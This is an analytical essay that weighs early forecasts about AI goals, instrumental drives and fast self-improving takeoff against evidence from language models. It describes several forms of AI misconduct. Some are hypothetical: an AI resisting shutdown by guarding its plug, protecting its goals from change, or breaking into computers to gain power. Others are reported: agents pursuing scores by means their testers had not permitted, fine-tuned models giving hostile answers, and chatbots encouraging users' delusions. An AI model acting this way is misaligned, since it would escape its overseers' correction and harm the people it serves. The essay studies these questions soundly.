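Developers have released language models as a series of fixed versions, which favours Drexler's forecast over forecasts of a single mind that learns as it acts. The evidence is fairly strong because Drexler was arguing specifically against the idea of a self-modifying agent. It would be stronger if fixed releases hadn't already been standard practice when he wrote in 2019.

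### Cyc and the source of breadth

Drexler's complexity argument failed largely because nobody had to assemble a language model's breadth by hand. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued over where such breadth would come from in December 2008, while discussing a project called Cyc. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had set out to enter common-sense knowledge as logical statements, such as one linking "Bob" to "engineer" through the relation "works as". An inference engine, a program that applies rules of logic, could then draw conclusions from these statements.

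Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a program that modified its own rules. He concluded from it that AI learned slowly because it had so little knowledge, and that people should enter knowledge by hand until a system had enough to read and ask questions for itself. Hanson found this plausible. He praised the "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" of Cyc's collection and expected serious AI projects to import it. He also reasoned that if content mattered more than architecture, the basic design of a mind, then a clever new design was less likely to put one project far ahead of the rest.

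Yudkowsky called most of Cyc "bogus". He proposed replacing every English name in a system with a random symbol and seeing what the system could still do. He said Deep Blue would play chess as before, while Cyc might still be able to count and check a few simple axioms. Hanson answered that replacing all the words a person heard with random ones would ruin that person's conversation too, so the test couldn't be a good measure of knowledge.

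A language model's result on this test depends on whether developers shuffle its token numbers before or after training. Before training, each token is only an arbitrary number to the network, so if developers shuffled the numbers and then trained on the same text, the network would learn the same patterns under different labels. Anyone with the key could translate its answers back into English. If they shuffled the numbers after training, the model would produce nonsense, as Hanson said a person would. So a system can learn a great deal from the relations between words alone if it has a powerful way of learning them, which Cyc lacked.

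*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective that scores the two men's predictions, gives Yudkowsky a clear win on Cyc. Cyc's database has grown to a claimed 25 million axioms, but the leading AI systems do not need it. By 2011 Hanson had accepted that Cyc might hold too little information or hold it in the wrong format. He could still be right that human knowledge matters in general, because Cyc tested that view together with one very laborious method of entering the knowledge.

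### AlphaGo Zero and human text

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), pointing out that the program had become stronger without centuries of human Go knowledge. It reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play, with a simpler design than earlier versions. He had once told Hanson that "our accumulated skills are crap", and thought the result supported this. He granted that Go was a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI. But he argued that if human knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains, doing without it should have been harder, even for a narrow program.

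Hanson replied that he had never denied that people would find more simple, general tools. Computers had long been superhuman at sorting lists and fitting straight lines to data, but these abilities hadn't amounted to general intelligence. Most software problems still required complicated combinations of tools, so he regarded AlphaGo Zero as one more tool and weak evidence either way. He said the complexity of systems that were both strong and broad would be better evidence. The human brain was arguably one such system, and there would eventually be artificial ones.

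Language models are the first artificial systems broad enough to use for this, and they give each side some support. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo observed that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, standard network with a lot of computing power beat all sorts of specialised algorithms. The retrospective emphasises the training data instead. GPT-4 learned from a significant fraction of everything people have written, and Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model listed 18 authors for the data section, more than for the architecture.

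| System | Source of its knowledge | How the knowledge got in | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Chess experts and programmers | Mostly by hand, with a search through possible moves | Chess |
| Cyc | Common-sense facts | By hand, as logic | Answer questions from its stored facts |
| AlphaGo Zero | Its own games | Learning | Go |
| Language models | Human writing, then scored practice | Learning | Many kinds of work |

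Only the language models combine human content with a general way of learning it, and only they are broad. Four systems are too few to prove that both are necessary, but there is good reason to think human content was. When two random players finish a game of Go, one of them wins, so self-play has something to learn from at the start. A network that starts by producing random text would almost never write a correct proof or a working program, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward. Pretraining on human writing makes a model succeed some of the time, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further, particularly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer much as the rules of Go determine the winner.

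The broadest systems of the past few years would have surprised anyone who thought human knowledge was dispensable, so Hanson comes out ahead on that question. They would also have surprised anyone who expected breadth to require many specialised components. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that Yudkowsky later claimed credit for this second result. He recalled having argued that people can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", whereas Hanson had thought that something like GPT-3 shouldn't exist. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also reports that searching the debate volume for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" didn't turn up the argument. Yudkowsky did say that a few deep insights would be enough for human-level AI, which is similar, but a very complicated machine can use a simple insight. He deserves some credit on architecture, though less than if he had made the prediction clearly.

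### Whether research takes a whole mind

One of Yudkowsky's predictions in the debate contradicts Drexler's picture more directly. He accepted that a specialised machine could beat people at chess, but doubted that one could match them at something like biology research "without a whole mind and architecture standing behind it". Research requires forming new hypotheses, planning over long periods and using very abstract ideas, and he thought a system with those abilities could learn many other jobs as well. He compared a narrow artificial biologist to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

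AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, is the best-known narrow success in biology. Determining a single shape in the laboratory could take months or years, so AlphaFold took over a substantial part of biologists' work, though it couldn't do anything close to a biologist's whole job. This fits Drexler's claim that research consists of separable tasks. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold leaves biologists to decide which protein is worth studying and what to make of a failed experiment.

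The systems that come closest to doing a researcher's job are all general-purpose. OpenAI's research agents run on language models that can also write essays and explain tax rules, and nobody has produced a comparable agent limited to AI research. Yudkowsky would have predicted this. But his claim is about replacing a person, and these agents still often fail at tasks that take a few hours, so the claim hasn't been fully tested yet.

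The agents fit his description less well in another respect. He expected a system that could *learn* many jobs, as a biologist can retrain as a programmer, but a language model has mostly learned its jobs before anyone uses it. Its skill at research is also more uneven than the phrase "a whole mind" suggests. OpenAI's agents, for example, are far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models to users.

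Developers train broad models because they can sell them to everyone, and they would do so even if a model could be good at biology alone. The breadth of the best research systems therefore doesn't show that research requires it. A better test would be to take a general model that is good at biology and train a smaller one to copy only its biological work. This technique is called distillation, and Drexler listed it among the ways of limiting what a system knows. If the smaller model could still plan a research project and recover from a surprising result, despite being very bad at law and programming, Yudkowsky would be wrong. He would be right if its biology got steadily worse as the other skills disappeared, and building a separate system for each kind of expert work, as Drexler imagined, would then be a poor approach.

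## Optimisers of a single fixed goal

A system can have every skill a researcher needs and still have only one aim. Omohundro and Bostrom based their forecasts on such a system. They took their description of it from economics, which exactly defines an agent that always does whatever best serves its aims.

### Choosing by expected utility

A utility function, U, gives every possible outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. If the agent believes that action a will lead to outcome o with probability P(o | a), the expected utility of a is

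EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

An expected-utility maximiser works out this sum for each action open to it and takes the action with the highest total.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Suppose its owners might unplug it before it plays any games. The robot can ignore this risk or spend some of its playing time guarding the plug.

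| Action | Chance that the owners unplug it | Wins if it stays on | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the plug alone | 50% | 1,000 | 500 |
| Guard the plug | 10% | 950 | 855 |

The robot guards the plug, although nobody gave it a goal about staying on. If the chance of the owners unplugging an unguarded robot were below 14.5%, leaving the plug alone would be better. A penalty of 400 for interfering with the owners would also change the result, because guarding the plug would then be worth only 455. Omohundro argued that a utility function about chess alone contains no such penalty.

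### Why different goals lead to the same subgoals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out the general argument as two theses, which Bostrom repeated in his 2014 book. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it could have. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which a system could use to count grains of sand as easily as to cure a disease.

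Bostrom argued that a machine could plan superbly yet lack the ability to grasp moral facts, even if such facts exist and motivate anyone who fully grasps them. He was answering the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise that counting sand is pointless. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defended a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible.

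The instrumental convergence thesis is that some subgoals help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples were staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had earlier called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom found the word misleading, since most people have good reason to file a tax return but feel no drive to do so.

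Keeping the same goals is the least obvious item on the list. Omohundro expected the chess robot to resist any attempt to make it value draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. But an agent might sometimes change its goals, such as by adopting a lasting commitment to keep its promises so that others would make deals with it.

Bostrom argued that even a modest goal could lead to unlimited demands for resources. A machine that only had to make 32 paperclips could never be quite certain that all 32 met the specification, so it might go on testing them forever. The argument holds only if the machine loses almost nothing by testing. Suppose success adds 1 to the machine's score, the initial risk of a mistake is 1 in 1,000, and each round of testing and repair cuts the risk tenfold. The first round raises the expected score by 0.0009 and the second by 0.00009. If each round also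 lowers the score by 0.0001, the machine runs one round and stops.

Drexler used the orthogonality thesis to argue against the forecast. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, then a highly intelligent system can have goals that are limited in time and resources. He also argued that a collection of services does not need a unified goal.

### Whether machines would become maximisers

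These arguments matter much less if advanced AI doesn't maximise expected utility. In a talk from March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro forecast that almost every sufficiently powerful AI, including all the systems others had presented at the conference, would converge on one architecture, which maximises expected utility. He argued that any other kind of agent can lose resources and get nothing in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would keep moving. At $100 a move, they would spend $300 on each circuit and end up where they started. Competitors exploit such weaknesses, and Omohundro expected that an AI able to modify itself would remove them in advance.

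In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the claim that AI could develop these drives from the claim that it very likely would. They considered the first claim nearly certain. The second needed extra assumptions, because people are not expected-utility maximisers and yet avoid losing money through repeated circular trades. People do accept small losses, such as by buying extended warranties, but these put little pressure on them to become fully consistent. An AI might also decide that becoming a strict maximiser was too dangerous, since it would then sacrifice anything its utility function had left out. Bostrom made a similar concession about inconsistent beliefs, which do little harm if nobody is there to bet against them.

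Armstrong and colleagues also pointed out that any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function. A system that writes a poem and then corrects a spreadsheet maximises a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else. Calling a system a maximiser is therefore informative only if its utility function is fairly simple and stays the same across situations. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called the earlier arguments "primarily philosophical" and offered formal models instead. Such models can clarify what a maximiser would do, but they can't show that a particular machine is one.

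*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) raises a different objection, that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves it searches. On this view, more computing power would never lead the program to try to stop someone unplugging it. This is right about Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero, which could only play their games. The argument is much less reassuring about a language model agent, which can run programs, open files and send messages.

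### What was a forecast

The paperclip maximiser was a thought experiment, not a forecast. Bostrom used it as early as 2003, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, to show that a harmless-sounding goal could be disastrous. Many readers thought the lesson was that people might give a machine the wrong instruction. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that a machine might end up with a goal nobody had tried to give it. The Alignment Forum's page on the idea is now titled *Squiggle Maximizer*, which fits this reading better because nobody would ask for a universe full of tiny molecular squiggles.

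Other claims in the same texts can be compared with language models more directly.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What language models can show |
|---|---|---|
| Any goal can go with any level of intelligence | Logical possibility | Almost nothing, since well-behaved models don't rule out other kinds |
| Agents with many different goals will seek resources and protect their goals | Conditional forecast | Something, if the models have lasting goals |
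| Almost every powerful AI will become a utility maximiser | Forecast | Whether systems are moving in that direction |
| Simple goals are easier to build than human-like values | Forecast | Which of the two developers actually managed to build |

Bostrom wrote in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal might still be hard in practice. People mistake the thesis for a forecast more often than any other claim.

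Present models may be too weak to test Omohundro's claim about the end state, and they don't modify themselves. But he also thought that systems of every design face pressure towards consistency. If he was right, models should at least become more like maximisers as they improve.

### Characters and task goals

Pretraining doesn't train a network to prefer one state of the world to another, because the text it has to predict already exists and changing the world wouldn't reduce its error. *Simulators* (2022), a LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, compares a pretrained model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to things that behave according to those laws. The same model can continue a story about a robot obsessed with paperclips with the robot's schemes, or a nurse's diary with the nurse's worries. Both characters have goals, but the same weights produce both,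 so it would be odd to call either character's goals the model's own.

The well-known forecasts did not include anything quite like a pretrained model, which takes in the motives of a great many people and can write as any of them. Bostrom came closest when he observed that a digital mind made from a human template might inherit human motives, but he was thinking of brain emulation.

Developers then train the model to play one character, usually a helpful assistant, and to complete tasks. This character is steadier than the ones a pretrained model plays, but it can still change. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) found that models stayed close to their assistant character when discussing code but drifted from it in emotional conversations or when discussing their own nature.

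Further training can change the character in surprising ways. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the model had probably learned something about the kind of character who would secretly write it.

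A language model's task goals are more temporary than the fixed goal in earlier forecasts. A user might ask for a working program in one conversation and a tactful letter to a tenant in the next, and the same model does both. It has no evident aim that governs what it does across all these situations, and such an aim was the defining feature of the single-goal optimiser.

Bostrom's forecast that simple goals would be easier to give an AI than human-like values has also been wrong so far. With human writing and some further training, developers can get a model to imitate a considerate person passably. They could train a model to print only the digits of pi, but this would give it a habit rather than a goal, and there would be no reason to expect it to plan how to obtain more computers for the job. A defender of Bostrom could correctly answer that he was talking about final goals and that a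 considerate manner is not one. But nobody has shown how to give a language model a final goal of either kind.

### Whether preferences are consistent

A model could play many characters and still have stable underlying preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models for such preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked each model which of two events it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question with the options in both orders to estimate how often the model chose each one.

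To turn these choices into utilities, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities one unit apart and each has a spread of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time. The closer a model's actual choices are to such predictions, the more it behaves as if it had a single ranking of outcomes.

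Larger models fitted these predictions better. Mazeika and colleagues looked for circular preferences like the one about Memphis. In the largest models, they found them in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the probability-weighted average value of its possible results, as the expected-utility formula requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

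This is the best evidence for Omohundro's view that more capable systems become more like maximisers. The evidence for instrumental convergence is more mixed. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. Larger models tended to dislike outcomes that gave them coercive power, and their moderate liking for other kinds of power did not grow with scale. But larger models were more averse to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, as Bostrom's argument about keeping the same goals predicts. The researchers cautioned that this did not show present models actively resisting such changes.

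The study's evidence is limited because it relies mostly on what models said they would choose. A good predictor of human writing would rank many outcomes consistently anyway, because people usually prefer health to illness and gains to losses. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different developers' models became more alike with scale, and suggested overlapping training data as a cause. Their method can also hide one kind of inconsistency. They showed each pair of outcomes in both orders, so a model that always chose option A would choose each outcome half the time and count as indifferent.

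One result even points away from a fixed goal. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices between money now and more money later closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, as people's choices often do. Someone who chooses this way might take $1,000 today over $1,100 next month, yet prefer $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. A year later, that person would want to switch to the $1,000. An agent with one fixed goal would not change its preference just because time had passed.

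### Whether mistakes are consistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question from the other side by studying how models fail. If a model pursues the wrong goal competently, its mistakes should all point the same way. A "hot mess" makes different mistakes each time. They separated the two patterns with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

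Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 9. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9, so its mean squared error is also 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

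The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models often reason longer on hard questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question were much more incoherent than shorter ones, but were correct about as often.

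Size had a less regular effect. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion weights, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster with size, so they seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

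Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Most of their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. A model that consistently gets a chemistry question wrong usually has a misconception, which is little evidence about its goals. The same problem arises with METR's agent running GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of the long tasks and always failed at another third. If it completed the remaining tasks half the time, variance between attempts would account for only a sixth of its error. The rest would be bias, or consistent error, but the obvious explanation is that the agent couldn't do some of the tasks, not that it wanted to fail them.

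They also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Of all the ways a complex system could behave, those that optimise one fixed quantity have "measure zero", meaning that a system chosen at random would almost certainly not be one of them. But developers don't choose networks at random, and training has made models fairly good at arithmetic even though correct arithmetic is also extremely rare among possible behaviours. The experimental results are more useful, though none of the models tested was among the strongest of late 2026.

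### How both results can be true

The two studies measured different things, which is why they appear to disagree about whether larger models become more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues asked models for a single letter and averaged many replies, so random variation between replies mostly cancelled out or went into the spread σ. Hägele and colleagues counted that variation as part of the error, and looked at tasks where it could build up over many steps. When they averaged o4-mini's answers in groups, variance fell in proportion to group size. A model can therefore have a stable average preference and still behave erratically on a single long task.

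The disagreement is also partly about what "incoherence" means. It is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes less erratic. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, although variance has halved and total error has fallen from 10 to 2.

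A dangerous maximiser needs both a stable ranking of outcomes and the ability to act on it over many steps. There is moderate evidence that today's models have such a ranking, mostly from their stated preferences. The models of 2025 were weak at acting consistently over many steps. Newer models are probably better at this, because METR's time horizons have grown so much, but being able to finish longer tasks doesn't show that a model has a goal of its own.

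### Knowing and caring

Language models know a great deal about what people want, and people have long disputed whether this counts against the earlier writers. In a 2023 LessWrong post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that it does to some extent. Yudkowsky and others had stressed how hard it would be to specify human values in a form a machine could use, since the values are complicated and leaving one out could be disastrous. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could already judge ordinary outcomes about as well as most people, and that developers could use its judgements as a measure of human values. He argued that a usable measure had therefore turned out to be easier to get than the earlier writers had suggested, though he did not claim that they had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

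Yudkowsky and others replied that the worry had always been about what an AI cares about, not what it knows. The earlier texts mostly support them. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined a machine that is given the goal of making people happy and puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. He wrote that the machine might well understand that its programmers hadn't meant this, but its goal would still be to make people happy, not to do what its programmers meant. Some popular examples were less clear. Mazeika and colleagues recall the household robot that finds no food in the fridge and cooks the family cat. The robot might not know how families feel about their cats, which a current language model certainly would, or it might know and not care.

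Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a more recent example in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). When asked how to treat someone with symptoms of psychosis, chatbots recommend telling the person to get some sleep, but they have sometimes encouraged delusions in conversations with such people. In these cases, the chatbots' knowledge failed to control their behaviour. This also makes the results on stated preferences less convincing, because a model's description of what it would do may differ from what it does.

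Soares goes further, concluding that training gives models "weird" drives that happen to produce helpful behaviour most of the time. He compares these drives to the human taste for sugar, which helped our ancestors eat well but now also makes people want biscuits. He argues that a model's everyday helpfulness doesn't show whether it cares about people or has odd drives, since either kind of model would learn to be helpful in training, and that the only useful evidence comes from situations where the two would behave differently.

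The logic is sound, but the chatbot failures could also come from a model slipping into the wrong character in a long conversation, without any steady drive behind them. Running the same conversations many times would help to separate these explanations. If the model encourages the delusion nearly every time, something systematic is wrong, but if it does so only occasionally, the failure looks more like a hot mess. Even a systematic failure might be a habit of flattery that appears only in some conversations, rather than a goal that governs everything the model does.

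Barnett was discussing how to measure values, so the reply about caring does not refute his argument. His argument weakens the earlier claim that specifying values would be an enormous obstacle. But a measure that works for ordinary answers may not work when a capable system searches hard for something that scores well.

### Pursuing a score

In several tests in 2026, AI agents pursued higher scores by means their testers had not permitted. Omohundro had described a related problem in his 2008 talk. A chess robot would need an internal counter of the games it had won. If its designers told it to make the counter as high as possible, it could stop playing chess and change the number.

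The agents' behaviour gives some support to instrumental convergence. Exceeding permitted limits can raise many different scores, so an agent doesn't need a special desire for power to do it. The behaviour also shows that a temporary goal can cause problems once associated mainly with permanent ones. This fits a warning from Hägele and colleagues. They chose tasks on which the score closely matched what people wanted, but they worry that where the two differ, better models will make fewer random mistakes and pursue the wrong score more consistently.

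None of this shows that the agents had a fixed goal. Each score measured performance on a task the testers had assigned, and the same model would have pursued a different goal if given a different task. A model would show evidence of a fixed goal if it steered unrelated tasks towards the same outcome, even when this lowered its score, and tried to prevent developers from training that preference away.

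A general drive to score well at anything would be harder to classify, because it is in one sense a single goal, but what it requires changes with every task. Testers could look for it by giving a model tasks along with good evidence that nobody will score them. A model with this drive would make less effort or look for something else to maximise, whereas one that had only learned to finish its work would carry on as before.

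## One agent that improves itself

A machine that cares only about paperclips is dangerous only if it is powerful, so Omohundro's and Bostrom's forecasts also needed an explanation of how a machine could become powerful. The most influential explanation is that the machine would improve itself, and each improvement would help it make the next.

### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines such a machine as one far better than people at every intellectual activity. That includes designing machines, so Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The version of the quote on Bookmate includes this condition, but organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* leaves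 it out.

The doubtful step in Good's argument is from better machines to an explosion. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 10% more capable, the second adds 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but capability levels off about 21% above the starting point. An explosion requires the gains to stay large, and Good's definition doesn't guarantee that.

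In another respect, he assumed more than he had to. A machine that was excellent at designing AI but hopeless at law or driving could still start the process, so the unevenness of language models offers protection only if one of their weaknesses is in AI research.

Good also thought that designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. Much of his paper is a theory of how groups of neurons might store memories and meanings. Developers built language models without any such theory, which affects how a model could improve itself. Its abilities are in its weights, and nobody knows how to make it generally smarter by editing them one at a time. To produce a better successor, a model would have to run experiments and then pay for another round of training, roughly as its developers do.

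### Weeks or hours

Yudkowsky meant a more direct kind of self-improvement. In an example from the 2008 debate with Hanson, someone asks an AI to write a better method of storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming job, except that the AI itself uses the old method, so it can install the new one and do its next job better. Yudkowsky thought this differed from people inventing farming or science, because those inventions didn't change the human brain.

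Yudkowsky defined the resulting takeoff, on page 235 of his volume with Hanson, as a fast, local increase in capability, where "fast" means "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". By the end, one AI is far smarter than anything else and can quickly produce technology that would take people decades. He expected this to include molecular nanotechnology, which the AI might begin by ordering custom proteins over the internet. Most critics doubted that the takeoff would be fast, but Hanson mainly objected to the claim that it would be local.

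Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.9994 more on average, the reaction dies out, shrinking to about a quarter of one percent of its original size after 10,000 rounds. If each releases 1.0006, the reaction grows to about 400 times its original size in the same number of rounds. He expected AI, similarly, to either stall or improve very rapidly. For example, a program that speeds up other programs can be applied to itself, but it gains perhaps 50% once and then has nothing left to improve. Growth at a pace people could follow would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he considered very unlikely.

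An AI could also cross the threshold by getting more hardware. Yudkowsky imagined one that would need 50 years to make the changes it had planned. It might break into poorly defended computers, or rent them, and gain 10,000 times as much computing power. He guessed that this could make it only ten times faster, which would cut the 50 years to five. Five years is still far longer than weeks, so the argument depends on later improvements, each of which he thought would be worth more because the AI would run it on all the new machines.

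Yudkowsky later loosened his timescale, writing on page 403 that a takeoff lasting two years would still support his main argument. Hanson answered that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a project secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of. A forecast of two years is much easier to meet than one of a few weeks, so a reader checking the forecast needs to know which version is under discussion.

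### A toy growth law

Yudkowsky warned that no simple equation could describe a real self-improving AI. One is still useful for seeing what he and Hanson disagreed about. Let I be the AI's capability, starting at 1, and let t be the time in years:

dI/dt = Iᵏ

| k | Capability at time t | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 / (1 − t) | Infinite after one year |
| 1 | eᵗ | About 22,000 after ten years |
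| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 36 after ten years |

The exponent k is the strength of the feedback. Suppose research speed grows in proportion to Iᵃ, and the difficulty of each further percentage gain grows in proportion to Iᵇ. Then k = 1 + a − b. If the AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder, k is above 1 and growth eventually explodes. If the difficulty grows faster, k is below 1 and the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

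Nobody knows the value of k. Measuring a and b would require an AI that did its own research at several different levels of ability, and at every developer, people still direct the research. Capability also has no natural unit. If researchers measured it by I² instead of I, a k of 2 would become 1.5 and a k of 0.5 would become 0.75. Both stay on the same side of 1, but a logarithmic scale would turn exponential growth (k = 1) into a straight line (k = 0). A steady rise on a benchmark index is therefore compatible with very different values of k.

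Under the same law, whether a small lead becomes a large one depends on k. Suppose a second project starts at 0.9 and the two never exchange anything. With k at 2, the leader reaches 100 shortly before the end of the first year, when its rival is at about 8. With k at 1, the leader stays 11% ahead forever, and with k at 0.5, its lead falls below 2% within ten years. Even with k at 2, the rival reaches the same level only about six weeks after the leader. A local takeoff therefore needs strong feedback, little copying, and a leader able to act decisively in those six weeks.

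Hanson found Yudkowsky's mathematics unpersuasive. He wrote that dozens of factors in a real economy speed one another up, and the total still usually grows exponentially. Anyone who picks two of them and ignores diminishing returns can calculate explosive growth. He also estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than 20 orders of magnitude to go from unimportant to running the world. To do that in a week, it would have to double about every two and a half hours.

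Yudkowsky rejected that figure. He expected people to spend some years getting the AI to a critical point, after which it would need to grow by two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology. Six orders of magnitude is about 20 doublings, or one every eight hours for a week. He and Hanson were partly measuring different things, since Hanson counted something like economic output. But Yudkowsky's lower figure would also be extraordinary, and neither had a measurement of an AI's growth rate to support his number.

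### Earlier attempts to improve the improvers

Hanson preferred to reason from cases that had already happened. He imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. The company plans to keep its main improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case he knew was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build better tools for the people who build computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The tools were brilliant, and most of the world now uses later versions of them, but they didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

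Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's loop was too weak because a better mouse doesn't improve the engineer's brain. He thought the arrival of human intelligence was a better precedent. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, yet chimpanzees have almost no technology. He took this as evidence that evolution had not run into steep diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, and he saw no reason for them to begin exactly at the human level.

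Hanson credited much of the human advantage to culture, which language allows people to accumulate. He also pointed out that later leaps were less one-sided. Humans displaced their nearest rivals almost completely, but farming spread about equally through farmers taking land and neighbours copying them. Edinburgh, which he named as an early centre of the Industrial Revolution, gained an advantage but did not take over the world. He thought the winners' advantage had shrunk because information leaked more easily each time.

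Language models fall between these precedents. They do some of the intellectual work of AI research, which a mouse can't do, but people decide how to use the results and when to train the next version.

### Four premises

The two men could not settle the argument from the precedents, so they spent much of it discussing what building an AI would involve. They disagreed on four points that people can now check.

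| Premise | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms matter more than computing power | Page 257: a desktop computer of 2008 could probably run a mind of roughly human ability | Page 497: AI succeeds when hardware is cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously |
| A few insights are enough | Page 445: "probably about ten more insights"; page 450: perhaps one or two | Page 10: most tools also need "thousands of small insights" |
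| Knowledge and improvements stay inside a project | Page 278: two AIs' thoughts are "effectively written in a different language" | Page 355: developers share standards and content, so none gets far ahead |
| A small team could do it | Page 436: "a brain in a box in a basement" | Page 439: isolated inventors don't outcompete the rest of the world |

#### Computing power

Yudkowsky offered the desktop figure as a very rough guess. He reasoned that evolution had designed the brain badly and that neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so a well-designed program should need far less hardware. He also listed plans that people hoped would produce AI without an understanding of intelligence. The first was to raise money for a computer as powerful as a brain and run the best available neural networks on it. He called this sort of plan hitting the problem with a big rock, but granted that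 some such plans might work.

Developers have since applied far more computing power to AI. Researchers usually date the boom in neural networks to AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012 that was trained on graphics chips. According to the 2023 retrospective that scored the debate's predictions, the computing power used for AI training then doubled about every six months until 2020, which would multiply it by about 65,000. The retrospective scores this point in Hanson's favor, and someone who had believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would certainly have been more surprised by the growth than someone who had believed Hanson.

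Some readers of the retrospective objected that training a model and running it are different. A laptop can run a small language model, so thinking may take little compute even if finding the right weights takes a lot. The distinction is fair, but the models that fit on a laptop are much weaker than the leading ones. Yudkowsky was also describing a mind that learns, and the laptop could not have trained even these small models.

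Another reader suggested that if someone had sent today's research papers back to 2008, researchers might have made quick progress on the computers they had, and that today's chips without the papers would have helped them less. Nobody can test this, but it shows the limits of Hanson's win. The methods people actually found need enormous computing power, but a method that needs less might still exist.

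#### Insights

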